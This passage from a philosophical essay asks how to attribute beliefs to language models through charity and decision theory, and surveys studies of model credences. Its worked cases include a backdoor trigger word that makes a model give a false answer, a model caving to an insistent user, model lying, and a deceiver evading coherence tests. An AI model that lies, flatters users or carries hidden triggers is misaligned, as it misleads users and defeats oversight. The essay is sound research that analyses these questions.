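McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation were inherently charitable, the traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise. He finds that absurd and concludes that charity is not required. On his alternative method, the interpreter first attributes perceptual experiences to the subject, and only then beliefs and meanings. If someone has vivid hallucinations of rabbits, for example, the interpreter can say that she falsely believes there are rabbits around.

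Davidson welcomed the result that McGinn calls absurd, because he thought it refuted scepticism. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, makes it easier to accept. Davidson's argument shows only that a brain in a vat, fed experiences by a computer, would not have mostly false beliefs about its environment. The argument leaves open that someone could be such a brain, with true beliefs about whatever environment it is in, or no beliefs at all. Thorpe also replies to the proposal to start from how things seem to the speaker. An interpreter can see that a cat is present but not that there seems to the speaker to be one, and it is hard to know how the interpreter could find this out without already understanding some of what the speaker says.

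This is a good defence of charity as a method, but it does not prove that every believer is mostly right. Davidson argued that language is by nature a means of communication, so an interpreter must be able to work out what a speaker means from public evidence. Ludwig replies that this guarantees only that someone with similar beliefs and a similar language could understand the speaker. Davidson's argument requires that any possible speaker could understand the speaker in any circumstances.

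Thorpe's reply to the experience-first method is also weaker when applied to a language model. A researcher can't observe a person's experiences, but can have a complete record of the tokens a model received. Receiving tokens may be nothing like having an experience, but an interpreter could still start with those tokens and ask what it would be reasonable to believe given them.

### What counts as a model's evidence

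Correspondence works best for beliefs that vary with the subject's surroundings. During a conversation, the prompt, including any documents or images in it, is the nearest thing a model has to surroundings. Suppose a user pastes in a railway timetable and asks when the next train to Leeds leaves. If a researcher changes the timetable and the model's answers change to match, the interpreter can treat those answers as Davidson would treat "Es regnet".

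A question about the capital of Australia is different, because the prompt need not contain the answer. The model's answer comes from its weights, and so from training. Davidson's interpreter reaches sentences like "Canberra is the capital of Australia" last, and interprets them by how well they fit with everything else the speaker says. So correspondence helps least with general knowledge, which is what people most often credit models with.

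Interpreters who use humanity or knowledge maximization need to know what the model was in a position to believe. If only the prompt counts as evidence, the model has only the insistent user's word to go on, and it is reasonable to believe someone who says they grew up in Australia. If only the training text counts, nothing a user provides, including the pasted timetable, could give the model a reason to change its mind. It seems better to count both, as we count both a person's memories and what they are looking at now. The comparison is imperfect because a person may remember reading something in an atlas, while training may leave a model able to repeat the atlas without any record of where the information came from.

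The training text also contains novels, propaganda, jokes and mistakes. Charity does not require the interpreter to assume that the model believes all of it, and the model couldn't, because the text contradicts itself. Wilson's rule already assumed that Charles was making reports, not telling stories. When a model says that Frodo returned to the Shire, a charitable interpreter can treat this as a report of what happens in the novel, especially if the model also says, when asked, that Frodo never existed.

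Widespread falsehoods that look like facts are harder cases. Suppose most of the training text on the subject says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model repeats this. An interpreter who tries to maximize the model's true beliefs has a reason to deny that it believes what it says. One who follows the principle of humanity will call it an honest mistake, because a person who had read the same text and couldn't check would probably believe it too. Knowledge maximization gives no strong reason to disagree, since the model may have had no good source for the truth.

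The principle of humanity seems to handle bad evidence best, but applying it means working out what we would believe in the speaker's place, and nobody has been in a model's place. Ludwig notes that when we interpret other people in practice, we can draw on what we know about our own psychology and on the fact that they have bodies like ours and live in similar environments. We can't assume any of this about a model. What we would believe after reading trillions of words, with no eyes and no memory of earlier conversations, is mostly guesswork.

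A recent proposal about models faces a similar problem. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists accuracy among its requirements for counting an internal representation as a belief. Instances of the representation should be true "where we would expect the system to have true beliefs". This condition allows for errors that come from bad training text, but to apply it, a researcher must already have a view about what the model should have learned.

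### An interpreter who knows less than the model

Suppose the interpreter wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model says that it is Canberra. If charity means maximizing agreement, the interpreter will be reluctant to say that the model believes its answer. They might decide that the model uses "Canberra" as a name for Sydney, or that it agrees with them and is lying. If neither interpretation works, they will conclude that the model is mistaken. In each case, they fail to recognise that the model knows what the capital is.

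Barry Stroud raised a more extreme form of this problem. He objected to Davidson that successful interpretation guarantees only that the speaker and the interpreter agree, and they could both be wrong. Two brains in vats that share a hallucination might interpret each other without difficulty. Thorpe replies that Davidson required the attributed beliefs to be true, not merely to match the interpreter's own. For example, the interpreter is trying to explain why the presence of a cat causes a Portuguese speaker to say "lá se vai um gato". An interpreter who is wrong about whether a cat is present has not explained this. Similarly, people who try to explain yesterday's events have to rely on what they think happened, but they succeed only if it did happen.

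Thorpe also argues that a standard of mere agreement leads to contradictions. An interpreter who is right about everything and one who is wrong about everything could both follow it perfectly. The first would conclude that a speaker believes she has hands, and the second would conclude that she does not believe this. If every conclusion a correct method yields is true, both conclusions are true.

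On the truth standard, the interpreter who believes in Sydney is mistaken, and the mistake doesn't affect what the model believes. But the interpreter doesn't know they are mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "maximizing agreement" a misleading summary of Davidson's principle, because an interpreter should attribute a belief they think is false whenever what they know about the speaker makes that more reasonable. For example, patients attribute such beliefs to a doctor who contradicts them.

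An interpreter can check some of their disagreements with a model against an independent source. If the model was right in 45 of 50 disputes, the interpreter should suspect that it is right in the next one too. This record is weaker evidence about claims that nobody can check if those claims are also the hardest. The principle of humanity can help here, because an interpreter who can follow the model's reasoning can ask what they would believe if they had reached each step themselves.

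### One hundred assertions

Suppose a model makes 100 assertions about geography, of which 92 are true and 8 are false. The false ones say that Sydney, Toronto, Istanbul, Auckland, Lagos, São Paulo, Zurich and Casablanca are the capitals of their countries. Each is its country's largest city. The other capitals that the model mentions, such as Paris and Tokyo, are the largest cities in their countries too. An interpreter could describe the model in three ways:

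| Interpretation | False beliefs | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes everything it asserts | 8 | 0 |
| The model believes the truth about all 100 matters | 0 | 8 |
| The model uses "capital" to mean "largest city" | 0 | 0 |

The sincere interpretation is charitable about the model's speech, and the one with eight lies is charitable about its beliefs. A simple score makes the conflict clearer. Let t be the proportion of the 100 matters on which the model's belief is true, let s be the proportion of its assertions that it believes, and let w be the importance, from 0 to 1, that the interpreter gives to true belief:

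score = w × t + (1 − w) × s

With the ordinary meaning of "capital", the sincere interpretation has t = 0.92 and s = 1, so it scores 1 − 0.08w. The interpretation with eight lies has t = 1 and s = 0.92, so it scores 0.92 + 0.08w. Counting the falsehoods as lies scores higher if w is greater than one half, and counting them as honest mistakes scores higher if w is less. The threshold would still be one half if 30 of the assertions were false. An interpreter who chooses w before reading the transcript has therefore already decided whether to count its falsehoods as lies.

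Several philosophers' versions of charity favour one answer from the start, though none is this mechanical. Davidson's interpreter provisionally treats utterances as sincere, and so begins by assuming that the speaker made eight mistakes. Siantonas calls this a severe idealisation and suggests that, for example, laughter from the listeners would be evidence against sincerity. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if humans produced outputs like a model's, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed they were doing so. He then asks whether the same is true of models.

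Knowledge maximization supports interpreting a false answer as a lie wherever the model had a good source for the right answer, because it credits the model with knowing that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. The principle of humanity supports interpreting the false answers in this example as mistakes, since people often confuse a country's largest city with its capital. If the eight falsehoods had instead concealed faults in a product the model was trying to sell, the principle of humanity would support interpreting them as lies.

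Wilson's rule favours the new meaning of "capital", because an interpreter following it assumes the model holds the asserted sentences true and looks for meanings that make them true. As with the retrained model, the interpreter can test this reading against other answers, such as the city the model names as the capital of the United States.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, give another reason to doubt it. They argue that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from the human text it came from. If so, "capital" keeps its ordinary meaning however often the model misuses it. They use this to defend the view that models are cultural technologies like printing presses, which have no beliefs to interpret charitably. But they also argue that models sometimes use new names to refer to new things. The view struggles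 to explain this, while attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to models could explain it.

A defender of charity can reply that it was always one constraint among several. Lewis's rationalization also requires a motive, and it is hard to see what a model would gain by lying about the capital of Morocco. The model's actions can also be evidence for or against a lie. Stokhof, in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, argues that even a perpetual liar can be found out, because people can't entirely control the connection between what they say and what they do. If a model agreed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, but booked a flight to Canberra when asked for one to the capital, the booking would be evidence that it had lied.

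The reply is correct, but it means that the evidence of lying comes from motives and actions rather than charity. Stokhof adds that nobody could detect liars this way if the liars completely separated their words from their other behaviour, and a model that only produces text has little other behaviour. If a researcher has only the transcript of 100 assertions, the number of lies they report may depend mainly on which version of charity they chose.

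### Charity and the five cases

When the model answers "Canberra" after being asked plainly for Australia's capital, every version of charity supports saying that it believes Canberra is the capital, provided that it has beliefs at all. Charity alone cannot show that it does, because if truth were enough, even an encyclopedia would have thousands of beliefs. Davidson avoids this result by also requiring a rational pattern in what the subject does.

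In the case of the insistent user, maximizing truth or knowledge favours log A, in which the model still believes the capital is Canberra but says otherwise. The principle of humanity gives the same result if the model's evidence includes its training text. Someone who had read hundreds of atlases would not change their mind because one stranger contradicted them, although they might pretend to agree to end the argument. If the prompt is the only evidence, the principle of humanity favours log B, in which the model has made an honest mistake.

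The boastful tour guide is a problem for any interpreter who treats all of a model's sentences as assertions. We could say the guide's lines ourselves without believing them, so under the principle of humanity the model can still believe that the capital is Canberra. Davidson's argument also limits how wrong the guide can be. If the guide got everything wrong, even whether Australia is a country and Sydney is a city, it would no longer be clear that the guide was talking about Australia.

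The principle of humanity applies most clearly to the model that a developer has retrained on invented reports and textbooks. We would believe that Sydney was the capital if we had read it in all our sources, so the model presumably believes it too. An interpreter who maximizes true belief would have to say that the model secretly knows the right answer or has changed what it means by "capital", and both seem far-fetched if it answers "Sydney" in every context. Maximizing knowledge does not support attributing the old belief either, unless there is some sign that the model can still use what it learned before.

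In the trigger-word case, it would be very uncharitable to say that the model changes its mind about Australia's capital whenever it reads "marigold". All the versions of charity therefore favour saying that it believes throughout that the capital is Canberra. They are less useful for explaining why it answers "Sydney", because a person with that belief would need a reason to lie, and reading "marigold" is not a reason. Under the principle of humanity, we might compare the answer to a password that someone has learned to give on cue. If that comparison is right, the answer is neither a lie nor a mistake, because the model is not asserting anything.

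## Rationality: belief as what explains choices

Charity could not explain why the model with the trigger word answers "Sydney". An interpreter who relies on rationality starts by looking for a belief and a desire that together make sense of an action, as Lewis's rationalization constraint requires. On this approach, a model believes that Canberra is the capital if that belief, together with some set of desires, best explains the model's choices.

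### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, an engineer calculates the next move from the voltages in the circuits. From the design stance, a programmer predicts it from what each part of the program is for. The computer's opponent usually assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out which move would be best for it. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs.

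*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates Dennett's view with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps us predict how bears might act as the climate changes.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman examine chat models from this point of view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their version of interpretationism, as Smolin and Wilder quote it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on such a view, very simple creatures could have such attitudes, and having them does not require consciousness or intelligence.

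An interpretationist attributes to a chat model whichever set of desires best predicts what it does across many conversations, whatever its developers may have intended. Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay that gets the date of a battle wrong. A model that wanted only to produce likely text might continue the essay. One that wanted to please the user would praise it, and one that wanted to inform the user would correct the date.

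This definition leaves open how rational a system has to be and how good the predictions have to be. Decision theorists have given precise answers to the first question, and recent experiments provide evidence about how well such predictions work for language models.

### How choices fix credences

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it. Suppose a woman is indifferent between receiving 60 points for certain and a bet that pays 100 points if Canberra is the capital and nothing otherwise. If every point is worth the same to her, her credence c satisfies:

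60 = c × 100 + (1 − c) × 0

So c is 0.6. But points may not all be worth the same to her. If she needs exactly 60 points for her train home, she may prefer the certain 60 even if she is nearly sure about Canberra.

Ramsey's solution was to measure values first. The interpreter finds a proposition that the subject doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which side of the coin goes with which prize, her credence in heads must be one half. The interpreter then looks for a third prize that she likes exactly as much as the coin gamble. Its value must be midway between those of the other two. Repeating this gives a scale of value, which the interpreter can use to work out her other credences from her other bets.

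*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), an economist's proposal for testing language models, explains the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's account of when a set of credences is coherent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that Canberra is Australia's capital and 0.5 that it isn't. A bookmaker could sell the model a bet on each claim, priced at 0.7 and 0.5 points, that pays 1 point if the claim is true. The model would spend 1.2 points and get back exactly 1, losing 0.2 points whether or not Canberra is the capital. De Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities avoids every such guaranteed loss if and only if it fits some probability distribution.

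The American statistician Leonard Savage recovered credences and values together in 1954. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each state the world might be in. He proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability P and a utility u such that they prefer act f to act g exactly when:

Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s))

Each sum runs over the possible states s. Savage's theorem makes strong assumptions. The person must consistently rank all conceivable acts, including many that nobody could perform. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, changing that shared consequence must not affect which act the person prefers. A consequence must also be equally valuable in every state. An umbrella violates this assumption because it is worth more in the rain. We could treat "having an umbrella in the rain" as a separate consequence, but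 the person would then have to rank acts that produce this consequence on a dry day.

Researchers cannot observe preferences among all conceivable acts, so Andrews recommends a test by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that needs only a finite set of choices. The experimenter gives a model a budget to divide among assets that each pay out in a different state, and repeats this at different prices. The choices pass the test if and only if some probability distribution and some utility function of a standard shape together explain all of them. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied such a test to a language model.

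Andrews emphasises that passing would not show that the model's beliefs were true or its goals good. A model that always bet, planned and travelled as if Sydney were the capital of Australia could be perfectly coherent. An interpreter who assumes only rationality can therefore attribute widespread error, which the charitable interpreter was reluctant to do.

### Recovering a world model from success

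Savage's axioms are strict, and existing models violate many of them. Several recent theorems replace these axioms with the assumption that an agent succeeds at a range of tasks, and show that its choices must then contain accurate information about its environment.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees some evidence and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not itself change the facts it will be judged on. The observer knows the agent's utility function. The observer then changes the environment, for example by making a disease more common or hiding a test result, and records what the agent does after each change. Write σ for one such change, Σ for the full set of changes the theorem considers, and π\*(σ) for the agent's optimal policy after σ. For almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment:

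the policies π\*(σ) for every σ in Σ determine G and P

Here G is a graph showing which variables cause which, and P gives the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the agent does slightly worse than the best possible policy, the observer can still recover an approximate model. For small shortfalls, the model's maximum error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find good policies after these changes.

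Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend this approach to agents that act over many steps. Let P be the probability that an action takes the environment from one given state to another, such as that pressing a button opens a door. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An observer who knows which goal the agent has been given each time can then compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy, with an error of at most:

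|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the button opens the door half the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. Agents that succeed at longer tasks therefore need more accurate information. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses the same idea for agents that choose partly at random and succeed only on average. For example, the agent must commit itself either to the door opening at most k times in n presses or to its opening more often than that. Let m be the distance between one half and the chance that the first bet succeeds, and let w be the probability that the agent chooses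 the worse bet. If δ is now the agent's proportional shortfall on this one choice, then:

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better bet has a 75% chance of success, m is 0.25, and an agent with a shortfall of 5% chooses the worse bet only 7.5% of the time. The observer can vary k to find where the agent switches bets, and so estimate how often the door opens. Nayebi also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory that works somewhat like belief, in that it distinguishes histories that lead to different predictions.

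These results explain why we should expect a capable system to be right about anything, a question that charity left open. But they assume that the observer already knows the agent's goals. They also show only that the information is implicit in the agent's policy, not that the agent has a separate internal state for each fact. And the information covers only what the agent's tasks depend on. As Nayebi notes, no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't affect whether it achieves its goals. For example, a robot that only opens doors could do so very well without having any beliefs about Canberra.

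Bellot and colleagues show a problem that can arise when an observer sees the agent in only one environment. Their example is a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. Its behaviour with these patients fits two causal models, which make different predictions for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The rates below follow from their equations.

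| Patients | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would give ordinary patients treatment 1 whichever model it had, so we can't tell which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when behaviour in one environment is enough to rule out a choice in another. Roughly, ruling out a choice is easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. The ambiguity is less serious than the one Quine described, because we could resolve it by watching the AI treat a single patient on the second drug. Richens and Everitt avoid the ambiguity by assuming that we see how the agent behaves after every relevant change.

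### One number behind sixteen answers

The theorems describe idealised agents. Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing credences to actual language models helps predict what they do. They used nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and had to predict which of two conditions would have the higher average outcome.

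The researchers asked each model for 16 outputs about every case. Three were judgments of likelihood, one of them a numerical probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. The researchers gave no further instructions for one decision, and for the other 12 they used one of three methods to tell the model when to act. They might tell it to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third, tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. All three imply the same threshold for someone who maximizes expected points.

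Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs. In the version of their model that covers all three kinds of instruction, the probability of accepting a bet, or of acting in some other way, is:

logit Pr(accept) = α + β [logit z − logit τ]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, α is a general bias towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply the model responds when z passes the threshold. Suppose α = 0, β = 3 and τ = 1/3. The odds of accepting are then the odds of z divided by the odds of τ, all cubed. If z is 0.6, the odds are (1.5 / 0.5)³ = 27, so the model accepts with probability 27/28, or about 0.96. If z is 0.2, the odds are (0.25 / 0.5)³ = 1/8, and the probability is 1/9, or about 0.11.

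To test this, the researchers estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood judgments alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood judgments. One measure was how often the predictions put two outputs in the right order, where random guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower.

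To test the formula in unfamiliar conditions, the researchers also fitted it to two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted responses to the third, and did the same with the three domains. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became noticeably worse for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

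Weaker models' responses still varied with z, but these models often didn't apply the threshold in the instructions. For example, they tended to require a higher z to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. They also found that z can differ between runs of the same model that have reasoned differently.

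This is the best evidence so far that credences are useful for predicting what language models do. It is most convincing where the predictions carry over to new kinds of instruction, because the formula could not have been fitted to examples of those responses. But the prompts mostly specified the models' goals, so the experiment is more a test of finding a model's beliefs when its goals are known than of finding both at once. The models also wrote out their reasoning before every answer and might have worked out a similar estimate from scratch each time. That would matter to someone who thinks a belief has to be a lasting internal state, though not to Dennett.

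### When stated beliefs and bets disagree

An earlier study, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), found much less agreement between models' answers and their choices. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They recorded each model's confidence, then gave it the market's probability and asked it to bet. The direction of the bet matched the model's confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more often than not. Yet the models' bets stayed fairly consistent when the researchers changed the payoff rule.

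The same researchers tested whether models revise their confidence correctly. They showed a model part of a patient's record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The models' revised confidence differed substantially from what their other answers implied under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. For most models, the revised confidence also predicted the true diagnosis less accurately than their initial confidence.

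Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set out two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief behind an agent's decisions. The first is that it should include everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions reflected something that its stated probability left out. In symbols, with θ for the true outcome, p for the stated probability and a for the action, the condition is:

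Pr(θ | p, a) = Pr(θ | p)

The second condition is that a higher stated probability should move the agent towards actions that are better if the patient has the disease. An observer can check both conditions without knowing the agent's utilities. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both hold, the agent behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent that really has the stated belief.

They tested four model settings on four diagnostic tasks. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations, but often only slightly. Adding Llama 4 Scout's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15%. The reduction was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one. Results in the other six were compatible with a weaker version of it.

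These findings are less contradictory than they seem. Pal and colleagues mostly tested older or smaller models, and Smolin and Wilder also found weaker models less coherent. Pal and colleagues also treated a single answer, or the token probabilities behind it, as the model's belief, while Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief from many answers, each of which could be noisy. Yamin and colleagues required the stated probability to leave nothing out, but Smolin and Wilder only required z to predict well, and it could predict most of what a model does while still leaving something out.

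The betting experiment also has a problem, because Pal and colleagues told the models that the market was fair but showed them its price only after recording their confidence. A model that had put the chance of some event at 40% might sensibly change its mind on learning that a fair market price implied 70%. Its bet would then conflict with its earlier belief, but perhaps not with its belief when it placed the bet. If it fully accepted the market's figure, it would have no reason to bet either way. This problem can't explain the failures to update correctly, but it makes the 79% figure less damaging than it looks.

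### How beliefs and desires trade off

Smolin and Wilder could estimate credences because they told the models what the stakes were. Without that information, the same choice can come from different combinations of belief and desire. Suppose a model accepts a bet that Canberra is the capital of Australia, in which it stands to win or lose one point. Let v be how many times as much the model cares about winning the point as about losing it. If the model maximizes expected utility, its choice depends only on the odds of its credence multiplied by v:

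- If its credence is 0.6 and v = 1, the product is (0.6 / 0.4) × 1 = 1.5.
- If its credence is 0.3 and v = 3.5, the product is (0.3 / 0.7) × 3.5 = 1.5.

Both products are greater than 1, so both models accept. The products are also equal, so if the threshold takes account of v, Smolin and Wilder's formula gives both models the same probability of accepting, even though one thinks Canberra is probably the capital and the other thinks it probably isn't but badly wants to win.

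An interpreter can sometimes distinguish a model that simply loves winning from one with a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital by offering a bet against Canberra. The first will take the bet and the second will decline. But no bet in points will distinguish the second model from one that has a credence of 0.3 and values points 3.5 times as much if Canberra is the capital as it does otherwise. This is why Savage had to assume that a consequence is equally valuable in every state. Without this assumption, an interpreter can multiply the probability of a state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and predict the same choices.

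A similar ambiguity arises in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026). Freedman and Toni asked models to choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, including safety and efficacy. A simple formula that gave each attribute a weight predicted 80% of the models' choices in new problems. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one identified by the formula only 61% of the time. A model that gives a lot of weight to safety may care especially about safety, or it may believe that safe drugs do more for patients' long-term health, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

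In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, possibly badly. They prove that any complete pattern of behaviour fits many such pairs. The agent may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what it does. It may be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option by its own standards, and want the opposite. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

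Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject these interpretations on the grounds that the true one is simpler. Any interpretation that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it, and each of the strange ones needs only that information plus a short instruction. The true interpretation may even be more complicated, because it also has to separate the agent's goals from its mistakes. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what the agent wants or how it errs, and that these assumptions can't come from its behaviour.

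One reply is to accept the conclusion and supply those assumptions. Lewis had already done so, since his principle of charity also applies to Karl's desires and rules out a desire to do exactly whatever he does. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues assume that how much an agent values an action can depend on the patient's true state, but not on which record the agent was shown. Otherwise, they point out, an interpreter could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wanted to act that way on seeing that record.

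Another reply is to learn how an agent errs in tasks where its goal is already known, and then use this to infer its goals elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explores this method with simulated agents. The method works only if the agent makes the same kinds of mistake in both settings. An observer can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's three interpretations fit the same behaviour but describe different processes, and a system that compares the outcomes of several actions before choosing one is not just producing a fixed pattern. Looking inside the agent means no longer identifying beliefs from behaviour alone, but Lewis never proposed to do that.

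Belief remains useful for prediction despite this result, since a credence that predicts held-out choices still predicts them. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that fitting behaviour is all there is to having a belief. If several interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, preferring one requires a reason other than fit.

### When the only acts are utterances

We can usually make reasonable assumptions about what animals want. If a hungry dog has watched someone put meat in the left-hand cupboard and then scratches at that door, we can infer that it believes the meat is there. We know from biology that hungry dogs want meat, and the dog's other behaviour confirms it. The dog isn't claiming anything by scratching, so we don't have to ask whether it is sincere.

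A chat model is harder to interpret in both respects. Its training might have made it want to inform users, please them, get high ratings or produce plausible text, or it may have no stable desires. Andrews describes conflicting evidence about whether models have coherent preferences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that the choices of larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested preferences in a new way and concluded that models are still some way from being fully coherent agents. If a model has no stable utilities, the interpreter cannot hold them fixed while working out its beliefs.

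The other difficulty is that most of a chat model's choices are themselves utterances, such as saying that it would accept a bet. Experimenters can pay people real money for accurate answers about their beliefs, but Yamin and colleagues note that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. So Smolin and Wilder's 13 decisions might show only that the model's statements about what to do fit its statements about what is likely. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* accordingly treats whether a model has dispositions to act as a separate question from whether it has internal representations.

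This matters most when a model might be lying. Suppose a model wants a user to think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It could say so, give the claim a probability of 0.95, and offer to bet on it. A model that sincerely believed the claim would do the same. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass their tests. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers currently lack the examples needed to evaluate a deception detector, because they don't have cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

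Utterances can still be evidence of belief when they serve some other purpose. A model also produces text to book flights, edit files or send money, and this text does more than affect what the reader thinks. If the model tells the user that a file is safe to delete and then secretly copies it, an interpreter can compare the statement with the copying. Even then, the interpreter needs to know roughly what the model was trying to achieve. The evidence is best when the task makes the goal obvious and the model gains nothing by keeping up a false impression.

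### Rationality and the five cases

When the model answers "Canberra" in a plain conversation, we have observed only one choice. It may believe that Canberra is the capital and want to inform the user, or it may just produce the most common answer. The case for belief is stronger if the model also plans a route to Canberra when asked for one to Australia's capital, addresses a letter to the Australian parliament there, and turns down bets on Sydney except at very long odds. A single belief would then explain many choices that have little else in common.

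Belief and desire trade off in this way when the user is insistent. The model is humouring the user in log A and has changed its mind in log B. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers they abandoned. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the more confident a model is in an answer, the more often it defends it, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident about. If a model gives in mainly when it is unsure, it may be treating the user's word as evidence. This explanation is less plausible for a model that gives in on something as familiar as Canberra.

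The flight booking helps decide between the logs only if the model chooses Canberra. If it books a flight to Sydney, it may simply have understood where the user wanted to go. A better test would be a task in which the user's opinion doesn't matter, such as addressing a letter to the Australian parliament on behalf of someone else.

The boastful tour guide's answer makes sense even if the model doesn't believe that Sydney is the capital. The user asked for a guide who gets everything wrong, so a model that wants to comply has good reason to say "Sydney" if it believes the answer is Canberra. It would need to know the right answer to be sure of avoiding it. Andrews recommends checking a model's coherence within one role at a time, since it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across roles. An interpreter following this advice could give the guide its own coherent set of beliefs,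 but a single set of beliefs, together with a desire to play the part, explains the model's choices both in and out of character.

Whether the retrained model now believes that Sydney is the capital depends on how far the change extends. If the model sends travellers to Sydney when they ask for the capital, looks for the parliament there and bets accordingly, rationality supports attributing the belief to it, because the belief, though false, explains all these choices. If the model says "Sydney" when asked directly but still sends travellers to Canberra, the retraining has changed what it says but not what guides its other choices. Bellot and colleagues give us a reason to test the model in situations unlike its retraining, because two models that behave identically in familiar conditions may behave differently in new ones.

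In the trigger-word case, the developer changed only the model's answer to one question. So if a prompt contains "marigold" and asks for a flight to Australia's capital, we would expect the model to book one to Canberra. If it does, the trigger has not changed what the model believes. It seems better to say that the answer "Sydney" has no rational explanation, like a leg kicking when a doctor taps the knee, than to give the model a desire to say "Sydney" whenever "marigold" appears. An interpreter who could add desires that way could explain any behaviour. If the model instead booked a flight to Sydney, and made other plans that treated Sydney as the capital whenever the word was present, the interpreter would have good reason to say that "marigold" changes its belief.

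## Causal and informational theories of content

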